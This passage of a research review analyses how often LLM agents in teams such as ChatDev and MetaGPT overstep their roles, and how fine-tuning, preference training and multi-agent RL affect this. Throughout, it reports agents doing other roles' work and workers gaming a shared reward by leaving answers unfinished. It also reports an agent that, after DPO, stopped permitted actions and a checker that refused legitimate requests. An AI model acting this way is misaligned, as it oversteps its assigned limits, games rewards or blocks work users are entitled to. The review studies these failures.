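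The most likely explanation is that the two studies detected overstepping differently. On SWE-Dev, Zhou and colleagues checked for the termination marker. They don't state their criterion for SRDD, but presumably it was the same. Yang and colleagues used a judge that ignored formatting, so a CEO agent that made a proper decision but omitted the marker would count as overstepping in Zhou's study and as faithful in Yang's.

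The difference in the roles covered doesn't help explain the gap between the studies. Zhou and colleagues covered the CEO and CPO, and Yang and colleagues also counted the Code Reviewer, which should have made Yang and colleagues' rate higher.

The two studies are compatible on SWE-Dev. The table above implies that the CEO or the CPO overstepped in at least 35.7% of tasks, if the CPO lapsed only in tasks where the CEO did too, and in at most 67.6%, if they never lapsed in the same task. Zhou and colleagues' two SWE-Dev rates are both within that range, at 46.4% on the strict reading of the marker and 67.0% on the relaxed one. So if detection explains the gap on SRDD, the marker must be much less accurate there than on SWE-Dev. This is more plausible if the 81.3% reported for SRDD uses the relaxed reading, because the comparable SWE-Dev rate would then be 67.0% rather than 46.4%.

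The runs themselves also differed. In one study, 97.1% of the untrained team's programs compiled, compared with 87.1% in the other. Whether a program compiles doesn't depend on how a study defines overstepping, so something else about the set-ups must have been different, perhaps the sampling temperature or the software environment.

Running both detectors on the same transcripts would resolve most of this disagreement. Until then, 42.7% is the better estimate of how often these agents do each other's work, because the method measures that and its authors checked a sample of the labels by hand. The 81.3% may be a fair estimate of how often agents fail to finish an exchange in the required form, which is a separate problem for ChatDev.

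### Model size, quality and running time

Larger models overstepped less in Yang and colleagues' comparison of three Qwen2.5 models. The smallest overstepped in 55.9% of tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model in 42.7% and the 14-billion one in 35.8%. (They give the smallest model's size as 2.5 billion, but Qwen2.5 doesn't come in that size, so it was probably the 1.5- or 3-billion model.) Three models from one family are too few to predict the rate for models a hundred times larger.

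In ChatDev with the 7-billion-parameter model, tasks with overstepping had the lower quality scores already described and also took 86% longer to complete. Overstepping may have contributed to the extra time, since a reviewer's rewrite takes time to generate and the other agents then have to read it.

But a long task also gives agents more chances to overstep. Suppose that each turn carries a 6% risk of a lapse, that half of all tasks take 4 turns and the other half 20, and that lapses add no time. About 22% of the short tasks and 71% of the long ones will then contain a lapse. Tasks with a lapse will average 16.2 turns and tasks without one 8.3, a 95% difference that overstepping did nothing to cause. Real tasks may vary less in length, which would make the effect smaller. The comparison therefore can't show whether overstepping lengthens tasks or longer tasks allow more overstepping. Hard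 tasks could also explain both the delay and the poor programs.

Reducing overstepping on the same tasks is a better test. Yang and colleagues did this in several ways, and quality rose, though not in proportion to the reduction. Adding good and bad examples to the prompts reduced overstepping to 25.9%, and having a judge send back bad responses reduced it to 15.3%, yet the quality scores were nearly identical (0.8125 and 0.8113). Each remedy also changes the agents' output in other ways, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with roles.

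### Larger teams and enforced roles

Maliha and colleagues instead report the share of individual turns that a judge considers consistent with the agent's role. In teams of ten agents that used the same model and had only their prompts to guide them, that share was 72.6% on EntCollabBench, which simulates office work with permissions and approvals, 70.8% on the more general MultiAgentBench, and 68.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

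That rate is far higher than ChatDev's. If each turn independently had a 27.4% chance of being out of role, 96% of ten-turn tasks would contain at least one lapse. The judge evidently counted more than doing another agent's work as out of role. Maliha and colleagues also replaced the team with a single agent, which had no other agent's work to take over. It still scored 68.1% on EntCollabBench, only 4.5 points below the team, so much of what the judge marked down can't have been agents doing each other's work.

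When different model families filled the ten roles, consistency on EntCollabBench fell from 72.6% to 69.7%, and with twelve agents from at least five families it fell to 67.4%. Consistency fell similarly on the other two benchmarks. Mixed teams may well be worse at keeping their roles, but part of the decline could come from using less capable models for some roles. The twelve-agent test also increased the number of agents and the number of families at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

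The TeamBench figures that Kim and colleagues report for enforced roles also don't give a comparable rate, because they count acts. A single verifier could make dozens of attempts in one run, so the figures don't show how many tasks contained a lapse. They show that agents kept trying to do forbidden work after the system had made it impossible, and that closing one route can coincide with more overstepping elsewhere in the team.

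### The claim that roles wear off

Maliha and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why a longer conversation could make an agent worse at keeping its role. The role prompt stays the same length while the shared conversation fills up with other agents' planning, checking and executing. A language model continues the text in front of it, so as the prompt becomes a smaller part of that text, the agent may begin to imitate the other agents.

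They present this as a hypothesis, and their pilot doesn't test it. The pilot compares averages for stable and drifted turns, but doesn't show whether the drifted turns came early or late. The averages would be the same if all the drifted turns had occurred in the opening exchange.

Their formula for an agent's cumulative drift after $T$ turns can't supply the missing evidence:

$$\mathcal{D}_i(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho^{\,T-t} E_{i,t}$$

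Here $E_{i,t}$ is the energy of agent $i$'s message at turn $t$, and $\rho$, which is at most 1, discounts older turns. Cumulative drift grows with the length of the conversation even when the agent's behaviour never changes. For example, if every message has an energy of 0.36, the pilot's average for stable turns, and $\rho = 0.9$, cumulative drift is 0.36 after one turn and 2.34 after ten.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most specific estimate of when drift begins, a median of 73 interactions. The estimate comes from simulating 847 workflows in office automation, finance and compliance, using assumptions about how GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet behave rather than running actual agents. Stability falls by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400, and Rath interprets the acceleration as a sign of feedback loops. But the rate of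 decline in a simulation depends on the assumptions built into it. The paper's small p-values don't show that those assumptions are right, because anyone can shrink a p-value by simulating more workflows.

Rath's simulation is only marginally about roles. Role adherence makes up about 8% of its index, which has twelve components, including the length of replies and the order in which agents call tools. The role component is the mutual information between agents and the types of task they handle, or how well one can guess the type of task from the agent. If a planner and an executor swapped jobs completely, the score would not fall, because one could still guess perfectly. The onset figure of 73 interactions also depends on the threshold. It marks when the index drops below 0.85, whereas Rath's own rule for detecting drift requires the index to stay below 0.75 for three windows in a row, which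 would happen later.

Rath discloses that the study used simulation, but papers that cite it tend to omit this. Yang and colleagues, for example, list *Agent Drift* among studies showing that agents leave their roles "in practice".

The persona drift that Abdulhai and colleagues observed in dialogue, mentioned earlier, makes decay in agent teams more plausible. But a persona is mostly a set of facts and attitudes to stay consistent with, while a role in a team is a set of duties. A reviewer could drop its persona of a terse veteran engineer and still never edit the code, or it could just as easily keep the persona and start editing.

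### What a ten-turn rate can and cannot show

The ChatDev rate of 46.4% over ten turns may sound like evidence of decay, since an agent that oversteps in almost half of its conversations seems to be losing its grip at some point. A small constant risk produces the same figure. If $h$ is the risk of a lapse in each turn, independent of all the others, then

$$1-(1-h)^{10} = 0.464 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = 1 - 0.536^{1/10} \approx 0.060$$

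So a team with a 6% risk in every turn, the tenth no worse than the first, would overstep in 46.4% of tasks. For Llama's 43.4% the constant risk is about 5.5%. Quite different patterns give the same total:

| Risk of a lapse | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | At least one lapse in ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 46.4% |
| Rising steadily | 1.1% | 5.5% | 10.9% | 46.4% |
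| Falling steadily | 10.9% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 46.4% |
| Only in the first turn | 46.4% | 0% | 0% | 46.4% |

The second row shows drift over a conversation, and the third shows an agent settling into its role. The last row could show a team whose CEO misreads the prompt from the start. A designer would want a different remedy for each, but the overstepping rate can't distinguish between them.

The totals that Yang and colleagues report hint that a single constant risk is too simple. In ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B, agents overstepped their roles in 42.7% of the 1,200 SRDD tasks. Those 512 tasks contained 987 overstepping trajectories, or 1.9 each. If lapses fell at random across tasks, that rate would correspond to at most about 670 lapses, so the lapses are clustered within tasks. MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B shows a weaker version of the same pattern, with 423 lapses where random scatter would give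 at most about 350.

Lapses may cluster in some tasks because one leads to the next. Once a reviewer has posted a program, later turns may copy that example from the transcript. This would be a form of drift over the conversation, but triggered by the first lapse rather than by length alone. Lapses would also cluster if some tasks invited overstepping from start to finish, for example because the request is vague and every agent tries to supply what is missing. The order of lapses within each task might distinguish these explanations, which totals can't do.

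### How to measure decay

In the basic measurement, researchers keep the weights and team configuration fixed, have a judge label every turn without knowing its position in the conversation, and plot the share of overstepping turns against turn number. To distinguish a 4% risk of overstepping in an early turn from an 8% risk in a late one by conventional statistical standards, they would need about 550 tasks that reach both turns. Existing benchmarks are about that size or larger.

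A plot of lapses by turn could still mislead. In ChatDev, late turns belong to different phases from early ones, so a plot for the whole team would confuse the effect of length with differences between roles, such as CEO and reviewer. Each role needs its own curve. If easy tasks finish early, only the difficult ones reach turn 30, and the curve will rise for that reason. Looking only at the first lapse in each task can make agents seem to improve when none of them has changed. Suppose half the tasks carry a 2% risk per turn and half 12%. The average risk in the first turn is 7%, but among tasks that get through nine turns without a lapse it is 4.8%, because most of the risky tasks have dropped out.

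An experiment could avoid most of these problems by giving a reviewer the same program and the same request after 2, 10 and 40 earlier turns in which every agent had kept its role, and checking whether it rewrites the program more often as the history grows. Repeating the 40-turn version with the role prompt restated at the end would show whether distance from the prompt causes any increase. Adding a single lapse to an otherwise clean history would test whether one lapse makes others more likely. None of the studies of ChatDev and MetaGPT described here reports such an experiment.

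There also seems to be no comparable overstepping rate for any frontier model released in 2026. The ChatDev and MetaGPT rates come from open models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the models used for MAST are about two generations old. Newer models very likely follow role prompts better in any one turn, but they also run for far longer. Moonshot reports 4,000 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.6. Over that many steps, a 0.1% risk of a lapse at each step would give a 98% chance of at least one.

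## Fine-tuning on transcripts in which agents kept their roles

The simplest way to train for role fidelity is to fine-tune the model only on conversations in which every agent does its own job, a procedure known as rejection sampling. Even a team that oversteps in almost half of its tasks produces plenty of these conversations. Zhou and colleagues tried this on ChatDev with two small open models. Overstepping fell steeply, although the way they counted it makes the size of the improvement hard to judge.

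### From transcripts to adapters

Zhou and colleagues ran ChatDev, with Qwen2.5-7B as the underlying model, on tasks from SWE-Dev's training set of 14,000. They kept a transcript only if both the CEO and the CPO agents produced the correct termination marker, which they took as a sign that neither had overstepped its role. From these transcripts they built one training set for the CEO and another for the CPO.

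The paper doesn't report how many transcripts remained after filtering. The untrained Qwen team passed the strict marker check on 53.6% of the test tasks. At that rate, a single run on every training task would leave about 7,500 transcripts.

Each of the two agents then got its own LoRA adapter, which adjusts the query, key, value and output matrices in every attention layer. These matrices control which earlier tokens the model draws on and what it takes from them. The adapters had rank 16, a scaling factor of 16 and a dropout rate of 0.05. Training used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and 32 sequences per update, for up to ten passes through the data. Zhou and colleagues saved a copy every 50 steps and chose the one with the lowest loss on 100 held-out examples. This selects the copy that best fits the transcripts, which isn't necessarily the one that oversteps its role least.

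They trained Llama-3.1-8B the same way, apparently on the same transcripts, since they describe collecting data only with Qwen. If so, Llama, unlike Qwen, was imitating another model's better conversations rather than its own.

The training loss adds a role-clarity term to the usual imitation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\phi) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clarity}}(\phi), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{clarity}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{ii}$$

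Here $p_{ii}$ is the own-role share from the clarity score, which measures how closely agent $i$'s text resembles its own role description rather than the others, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term. The penalty is 0.60 for an own-role share of 0.55 but only 0.13 for a share of 0.88, so training pushes the shares up. Zhou and colleagues report neither $\lambda$ nor the softmax temperature, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess both.

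### Results with both agents tuned

On SWE-Dev's 500 test tasks, fine-tuning both agents reduced the overstepping rate from 46.4% to 8.4% for Qwen and from 43.4% to 0.2% for Llama.

Filtering could have skewed the training data towards easy tasks, because the untrained Qwen team passed the marker check slightly more often on those. There is no sign that this did any harm, since the tuned Qwen team overstepped less often on hard tasks (6.8%) than on easy ones (10.0%).

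A rate of 8.4% may still be too high for a team that runs longer than the test's ten turns. If the risk is the same in every turn, it is now $1 - 0.916^{1/10}$, or about 0.9% per turn, down from 6%. Over a hundred turns, that would give a 58% chance of at least one lapse. Llama's single lapse implies a chance of only about 2% over a hundred turns, but one event is a poor basis for an estimate. Llama's true ten-turn rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%, which would give about 11% over a hundred turns. These figures all assume that behaviour learned for ten-turn conversations is equally reliable in much longer ones, which nobody has tested for these models.

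### What the clarity loss adds

Zhou and colleagues also trained both models without the clarity term, keeping everything else the same.

| Model | Training | Overstepping rate | Clarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 46.4% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Filtered transcripts | 10.6% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Filtered transcripts and clarity loss | 8.4% | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.4% | 0.50 |
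| Llama-3.1-8B | Filtered transcripts | 0.0% | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Filtered transcripts and clarity loss | 0.2% | 0.85 |

Imitating filtered transcripts accounts for 35.8 points of Qwen's 38-point improvement and all of Llama's. Adding the clarity loss gave Qwen a net gain of 11 tasks out of 500. If the two test runs were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Llama did worse by one task with the clarity loss.

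The clarity loss may still help a little. Zhou and colleagues also tested teams in which only one of the two agents was tuned, and across both models, adding the loss gave better results in five of the six comparisons. The largest difference was for Qwen with only the CPO tuned, at 18.0% with the loss and 23.0% without it.

The term clearly raises the clarity score, which it was designed to do. Without the term, the score barely moved, yet overstepping fell by three quarters for Qwen and disappeared for Llama, so the score can't be a good guide to whether agents keep their roles.

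This is partly because training applies the term only to transcripts that have already passed the filter, so the term never penalises the model for writing something out of role. It changes how the model represents text that is already in role. That could affect what the model writes later, but only indirectly, through the internal states the model also uses to make predictions.

The ablation did not include a model trained on unfiltered ChatDev transcripts, so the results show that fine-tuning on filtered data works, but not how much of the benefit comes from filtering. Almost half of an unfiltered set would fail the marker check, and imitating those transcripts would presumably teach the wrong habit, but practice with ChatDev's conversations alone might account for some of the improvement.

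### Learning the role or learning the marker

The marker served both to filter the training transcripts and to test the model. A model that imitates transcripts containing the marker will learn to print it, and the test then counts the model as having kept its role. Qwen did learn the format, as the gap between its strict and relaxed overstepping rates shrank from 20.6 points to 0.6.

It probably learned more than that, since Yang and colleagues also found a large reduction when they repeated this kind of fine-tuning with a judge that ignores formatting. But even a perfect judge couldn't rule out another explanation. The marker ends a discussion in ChatDev, so an agent that learns to print it sooner has fewer turns in which to overstep, even if it is just as likely as before to overstep in any given turn. Reporting lapses per turn as well as per task would show whether this is happening.

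Two further experiments would help. The first would train on transcripts that have the marker but in which a judge found overstepping. If the marker-based rate falls as far as it did for Zhou and colleagues, that rate is mostly measuring format. The second would remove the marker from the training data, let the software close each discussion, and check whether a judge still finds less overstepping.

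### Effects on the finished software

Zhou and colleagues measured the quality of the software on SRDD's 1,200 requests, using the versions of both models trained with the clarity loss:

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.7002 | 0.7272 | 0.7106 | 0.7635 |
| Executability | 0.9713 | 0.9561 | 0.8243 | 0.8716 |
| Consistency | 0.3593 | 0.3894 | 0.3218 | 0.3937 |
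| Composite | 0.6769 | 0.6909 | 0.6174 | 0.6763 |

The composite is the plain average of the other three measures. Qwen's composite rose by only 0.014, and about 18 more of its programs failed to compile. Llama improved on every measure. Part of its gain may have little to do with roles, because Llama was trained on Qwen's transcripts and could have learned how Qwen discusses requirements as well as how it keeps its role.

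Zhou and colleagues call the composite a "task success rate", but that name is too generous. The completeness score checks for unfinished placeholders, the executability score checks that the program compiles, and the consistency score compares embeddings of the request and the code. A program with no placeholders that compiles but does the wrong thing could score well on all three. Running SWE-Dev's developer-written unit tests before and after training would have been a better check.

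The paper also gives no quality figures for the models trained without the clarity loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether that loss or the filtered transcripts caused the improvement. The transcripts are the more likely cause, because the clarity loss did little to reduce overstepping.

### What to filter on

Task success, the obvious alternative to a marker for selecting transcripts, is a poor test of whether agents kept their roles. Filtering on success keeps a transcript in which the reviewer rewrote the program correctly, and it discards one in which the reviewer gave sound advice that the programmer misapplied. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) did not filter on success when they trained critics for coding agents in *Steer, Don't Solve*, for the second of these reasons. They argue that success depends more on the coding agent than on the critic.

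The closest comparison of filters comes from a single-agent study, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026), which trained a Qwen3-8B agent that uses tools for banking, travel and office work. Some of the text its tools return contains instructions planted by an attacker. A fixed program, compiled from a written policy, flags each forbidden action, such as a payment to someone the user never named. These prohibitions resemble the "must not" row of a role contract, although the agent has no colleagues whose work it could take over.

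Training on successful transcripts reduced the share of runs with a violation from 37.2% to 30.8%. Requiring the transcripts to be free of violations too reduced it slightly further, to 28.8%, but 499 of the 570 successful training transcripts already met that requirement. The stricter filter could matter more for roles, because overstepping a role doesn't reliably make a task fail.

The policy program also made mistakes. In 26 of the 71 successful transcripts it flagged, it had refused something the user had asked for, so those transcripts were not used as good examples in training. Yu recommends running a checker over the untrained agent's transcripts before training, to see whether it blocks legitimate work. A role filter needs the same test, because if it rejects every review that quotes a line of code, the trained reviewer will learn to give vague advice.

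Another problem is that Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which both agents stayed in role, so the training data had no examples of how to respond after the other agent overstepped. A CPO trained this way has no example of declining a finished product design from the CEO and asking instead for the decision it needed. *Bridging the Capability Gap* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses a similar problem by training an executor on the plans its planner actually produces, including poor ones, while a stronger model corrects the executor's replies. The same approach could work for roles, by keeping the flawed history and replacing only the next message with one that stays in role.

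### Adding examples of overstepping

Preference training adds the explicit signal about what to avoid that imitation lacks. Each example is a pair of responses to the same input, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. For a reviewer, $y^+$ might list the missing features and stop, while $y^-$ lists them and goes on to post a new program. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

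$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ scales the comparison. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model and no new attempts during training.

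Yu used DPO after the imitation stage and varied the rejected examples while keeping the same pool of preferred ones:

| Training | Rejected examples | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37.2% |
| Imitation of clean successes | None | 28.8% |
| Imitation, then DPO | Failed runs without violations | 31.9% |
| Imitation, then DPO | Any failed runs, 55% of them with violations | 20.2% |
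| Imitation, then DPO | Runs with violations | 10.3% |

DPO helped only when the rejected examples contained the behaviour it was supposed to remove. The number of pairs doesn't explain this. There were 113 pairs with violations and 73 without, but training on only 73 of the pairs with violations gave an even lower violation rate, 6.2% in a single run.

Ending the rejected example right after the forbidden action also seemed to help. In one run of each version, violations occurred in 9.2% of runs with this cutoff, against 16.9% when the examples ended at a random point. The difference was uncertain, but work on single agents supports the idea. *SEAlign* (2025) observes that most software-engineering transcripts look alike apart from a few critical actions, and *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) builds its pairs at the step where a different action would have turned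 failure into success. A role lapse is often confined to a few actions too. In the reviewer's case, everything up to "Here is an updated version of the code" was acceptable, so a pair that differs only from there on isolates the behavior to change.

These results don't show that preference pairs would beat filtered transcripts in ChatDev. Imitation alone removed about three quarters of Qwen's overstepping there, but less than a quarter of the violations in Yu's experiment, which had only 158 transcripts to imitate. The behaviours also differ. Every good ChatDev transcript contains the marker, so imitating them directly trains the behaviour being tested, but a good banking transcript only lacks a bad payment, and a model can easily fail to learn from that absence.

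Training on bad examples can also teach an agent to avoid actions it is allowed to take. After DPO, Yu's agent made permitted payments in 2.2% of runs, down from 24.4%, and its success rate on the travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. On an airline benchmark, a model trained with DPO committed no violations in 60 simulations because it had stopped changing bookings altogether.

In a team, the corresponding failure is a reviewer that has learned to avoid code and no longer points out where the bug is. Yu concludes that the training data must show a restricted action in both permitted and forbidden contexts, but this wasn't always enough. The travel agent stopped creating calendar events even though the data contained 25 legitimate ones. If an adapter only plays a reviewer that may not edit, losing the ability to edit does no harm. A shared model that also plays the Programmer, or a reviewer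 whose prompt sometimes allows bug fixes, needs examples of both permitted and forbidden edits.

### Preference data for critics and planners

Researchers have trained critics, verifiers and planners on role-specific data for some time, but mostly to make the team's answers more accurate. An early example is *MALT* (2024), which trained a generator, a verifier and a refiner. It labelled each agent's outputs by whether they tended to lead to a correct final answer, fine-tuned each agent on the outputs that did, and then trained the verifier and the refiner further on preference pairs.

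Later work scores an agent's message by its effect on the next agent, which can reward an agent for overstepping its role. In *SEPAL*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train critics for question-answering models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. To score a critique, they sample ten revised answers from the agent that receives it and count how many are correct. One critique counts as better than another if its share of correct answers is at least 0.6 higher. A critique that simply states the right answer would score very well. Their results measure accuracy, so a critic that had started answering the questions itself would look like a success. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) warns of the same outcome on short tasks, where a critic's best strategy may be to solve the problem and have the other model copy its solution.

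Zhu and colleagues create a similar incentive for planners. They prefer the plan that gives the executor the lowest perplexity on the correct tool calls, meaning the plan that leads the executor to assign those calls the highest probability. In one of their examples, the planner writes "Calculate the total number of units in the entire building" and the executor turns this into a calculator call for 15 × 8. If the planner wrote out the calculator call itself, the executor's output would be almost perfectly predictable, but the planner would have done the executor's job.

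Gandhi and colleagues come closest to training a critic for its role. Their critic may point out errors and suggest a direction, but may not give the coding agent commands or code. They first fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, which worked under the same restriction. After this training, an automated judge rated only 29% of the student's critiques as both correct and specific, compared with 67% of the teacher's. Most of the student's other critiques pointed in the right direction but were too vague to use.

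They then applied DPO to the smaller model. For each situation, the model wrote ten critiques, and a judge chose the best and worst based on correctness and clarity. This raised the share of software bugs that six different coding agents fixed by 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points over imitation alone. But neither criterion covers the ban on concrete actions, and the clearest advice is often the exact command to run. If this training makes the critic more specific, it could also lead the critic to start doing the coding agent's job.

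It is safer for the designer to first discard every critique or plan that breaks the role contract, and then choose the most helpful of the rest. The discarded candidates can serve as rejected examples, especially the helpful ones, because an accuracy score would otherwise reward them.

### How many transcripts

The amount of data in these experiments varies widely. Yang and colleagues used 800 transcripts per role, about a tenth of the number that Zhou and colleagues may have had. Ren and colleagues used between 6,902 and 8,313 correct answers per role, depending on the model. In Yu's experiment, only 28 preference pairs reduced violations from 29.5% to 17.3%, and the benefit levelled off between 56 and 113 pairs.

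Based on these numbers, a team trying to correct one well-defined lapse could probably start with about a hundred carefully checked pairs, which a person can read in a day or two, instead of thousands of transcripts that passed an automatic filter. The numbers don't establish a general minimum, because the tasks differ and only Yu varied the amount of data. The held-out set needs as much care as the training pairs. Yang and colleagues chose among saved copies of their adapters by testing them on 300 tasks in which the untrained model had overstepped its role. This tests role-keeping more directly than measuring how well a copy predicts the text of good transcripts.

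## Setting up reinforcement learning so that each role gets its own signal

Reinforcement learning gives an agent only a score, without the examples of its job that fine-tuning provides. In a team, the designer must decide which agents' weights the score should change, which messages to compare with each other, and what the score should measure. Most experiments on these choices measured how often the team got the right answer, not whether agents kept their roles, so much of the evidence about roles is indirect.

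### Shared or separate weights

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compares shared and separate policies for Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. It covers three kinds of team:

- a generator writes an answer and an evaluator criticises it, after which the generator may revise;
- three generators answer independently and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers;
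- an orchestrator divides up the problem, up to three workers attempt it, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

The researchers trained each combination of team, task and model size once with a shared policy and once with a separate LoRA adapter for each role, for a total of 36 runs. Agents with the same role, such as the three workers, shared an adapter. The team made eight complete attempts at each problem, and every message in an attempt received the same reward, based only on the final answer.

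At their best checkpoints, separate policies were more accurate than shared ones in 16 of the 18 comparisons, by up to 10 percentage points, but they were also more likely to get worse afterwards. The 4-billion-parameter voting team with separate policies reached 68.1% in mathematics at step 100 and had fallen to 54.9% by step 215. For five of the nine mathematics teams, the shared policy was ahead at the last step both versions reached. Most of the shared runs ended soon after their peak, so they had less time to decline and may look more stable than they are. Each combination was run only once, so chance could also explain some of the smaller differences.

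Part of the decline comes from how often the training software updated the weights, a setting unrelated to roles. It made one update for every 512 messages. Three generators produce three times as many messages as one aggregator, so the generators' adapter received three updates per training step and the aggregator's received one. When the researchers combined the generators' three updates into one, the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team no longer declined, even over a longer run. They interpret this as delaying the decline rather than removing it. The number of updates can't be the whole explanation, because the shared adapter received even more of them and didn't decline during its run.

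Much of the accuracy gain also comes from the amount of text a team is allowed to write. At 4 billion parameters, the generator and evaluator with separate policies solved 75.2% of the mathematics problems, while a single agent trained alone solved 66.6%. The single agent's score rose to 76.3% when its response could be three times as long.

### How the work moved between roles

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* doesn't report an overstepping rate, but it does grade the workers' own answers separately from the team's. For the 4-billion-parameter orchestrator team with separate policies, the mathematics results were:

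| Training step | Worker answers cut off at the length limit | Workers' average accuracy | At least one worker correct | Team correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 45% | 63% | 54% |
| 60 | 8% | 51% | 69% | 61% |
| 100 | 20% | 56% | 73% | 68% |
| 120 | 29% | 54% | 69% | 66% |
| 180 | 62% | 34% | 47% | 61% |

By step 180 the team was still more accurate than before training, but the workers were less accurate. In at least 14% of problems (61% minus 47%), the team gave the right answer when no worker had. In most of these cases the synthesizer must have found the answer itself, perhaps by finishing a worker's incomplete calculation. If its role prompt allows it only to combine the workers' answers, it overstepped its role in those cases.

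The shared reward probably encouraged workers to leave answers unfinished. At step 180, 43% of the unfinished worker answers belonged to attempts that earned the reward, compared with 23% before training. An agent trained alone earned almost nothing for an unfinished answer. As the synthesizer gets better at making up for bad work, finishing an answer makes less difference to a worker's reward. Between steps 100 and 180, the team's accuracy fell by only seven points while the workers' accuracy fell by 22, so the team's score did not show most of the workers' decline.

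Sharing a policy between roles carries a different risk, that one role's behavior will spread to another. An earlier version of the paper describes evaluators that began doing the generator's work after shared-policy training. The 0.6-billion-parameter evaluator started writing Python solutions to programming problems, and the 1.7-billion-parameter one wrote long solutions to mathematics problems. In the voting team, the 4-billion-parameter aggregator wrote long justifications instead of a brief selection. The observations come from 100 sampled problems at each of three checkpoints, with one training run per case, so they show that overstepping can develop under a shared policy but not how often it does.

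Measurements in the revised paper suggest that the role with short messages dominates the shared weights, rather than the role with the longest or most distinctive messages, as the earlier version proposed. The training loss averages over the tokens in each message before averaging over messages, so a 155-token selection from the aggregator carries as much total weight as a 3,260-token solution from a generator, and each token of the selection counts 21 times as much. These lengths are typical of the late stage of one of the voting runs.

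The researchers tested this by weighting each message's loss by the average length for its role. With this weighting, the voting team that shared a 1.7-billion-parameter policy made most of its improvement by step 136 instead of step 281, close to the 109 steps that separate policies needed. Its performance later declined, as it had for the team with separate policies. Designers who want one model to play several roles should therefore check how the loss weights short and long messages before concluding that the roles can't share weights.

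### Comparing messages that had the same job

GRPO compares the rewards of different attempts, which is fair only when the attempts respond to the same input. In a team, the input also includes the role prompt and everything the other agents have written. A planner's first message and an executor's third respond to different inputs, so their rewards aren't comparable.

Suppose two planner messages earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and two executor messages earn 0.3 and 0.1, perhaps because the executor's job is harder. If training pools all four, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.32:

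| Message | Reward | Advantage when pooled | Advantage within its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better planner message | 0.9 | +1.26 | +1 |
| Worse planner message | 0.7 | +0.63 | −1 |
| Better executor message | 0.3 | −0.63 | +1 |
| Worse executor message | 0.1 | −1.26 | −1 |

Pooling rewards across roles reinforces the worse planner message and discourages the better executor message. Grouping by role corrects the sign of both advantages. The error can't occur when every agent receives the same reward of 0 or 1, because a success is never below the group's average and a failure is never above it. It can occur when a designer introduces partial credit or separate rewards for each role.

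Pooling can also make some agents' updates much larger than others'. To address this, Feng and colleagues' Dr. MAS (2026) subtracts each agent's average reward and divides by that agent's standard deviation. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* uses the same per-agent normalisation, but its worker agents still stopped finishing their answers. Normalisation corrects the scale of each agent's signal but doesn't change which behaviour the reward favours.

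Grouping by role also leaves some unfair comparisons, because an aggregator that receives three correct answers will usually score higher than one that receives three wrong answers, however carefully each chooses. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Stronger Together* with AT-GRPO (agent- and turn-wise GRPO), which compares only messages written by the same agent at the same turn from the same history.

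The usual method has a team make several complete attempts at a task. These attempts diverge after the first messages, so every later message has a unique history and forms a group of one, which provides no training signal. AT-GRPO instead samples four candidate messages whenever an agent has to act, scores them, and continues the conversation from the best one. For two agents and four turns, this takes 32 messages, the same as four complete attempts.

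One drawback of AT-GRPO is that it has to score every candidate message rather than wait for the final answer. Always continuing from the best candidate also gives agents less practice dealing with other agents' poor work.

Zhao and colleagues tested AT-GRPO on Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. On a path-planning task with the smaller model, training two agents together raised the team's accuracy from 10% to 96% when they shared a policy and to 97% when each had its own. A single agent trained with ordinary GRPO reached 11%. Two agents trained separately and then put together reached only 16%, so most of the gain came from training them as a team.

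Neither separate nor shared policies were consistently better. Separate policies beat a shared one by an average of 2.4 points on three programming benchmarks with the smaller model. On OlympiadBench, a mathematics benchmark, the shared policy scored 39.6%, compared with 35.2% for separate policies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that sharing helps when the jobs overlap, as they do when an agent that uses a calculator must also reason about what to calculate.

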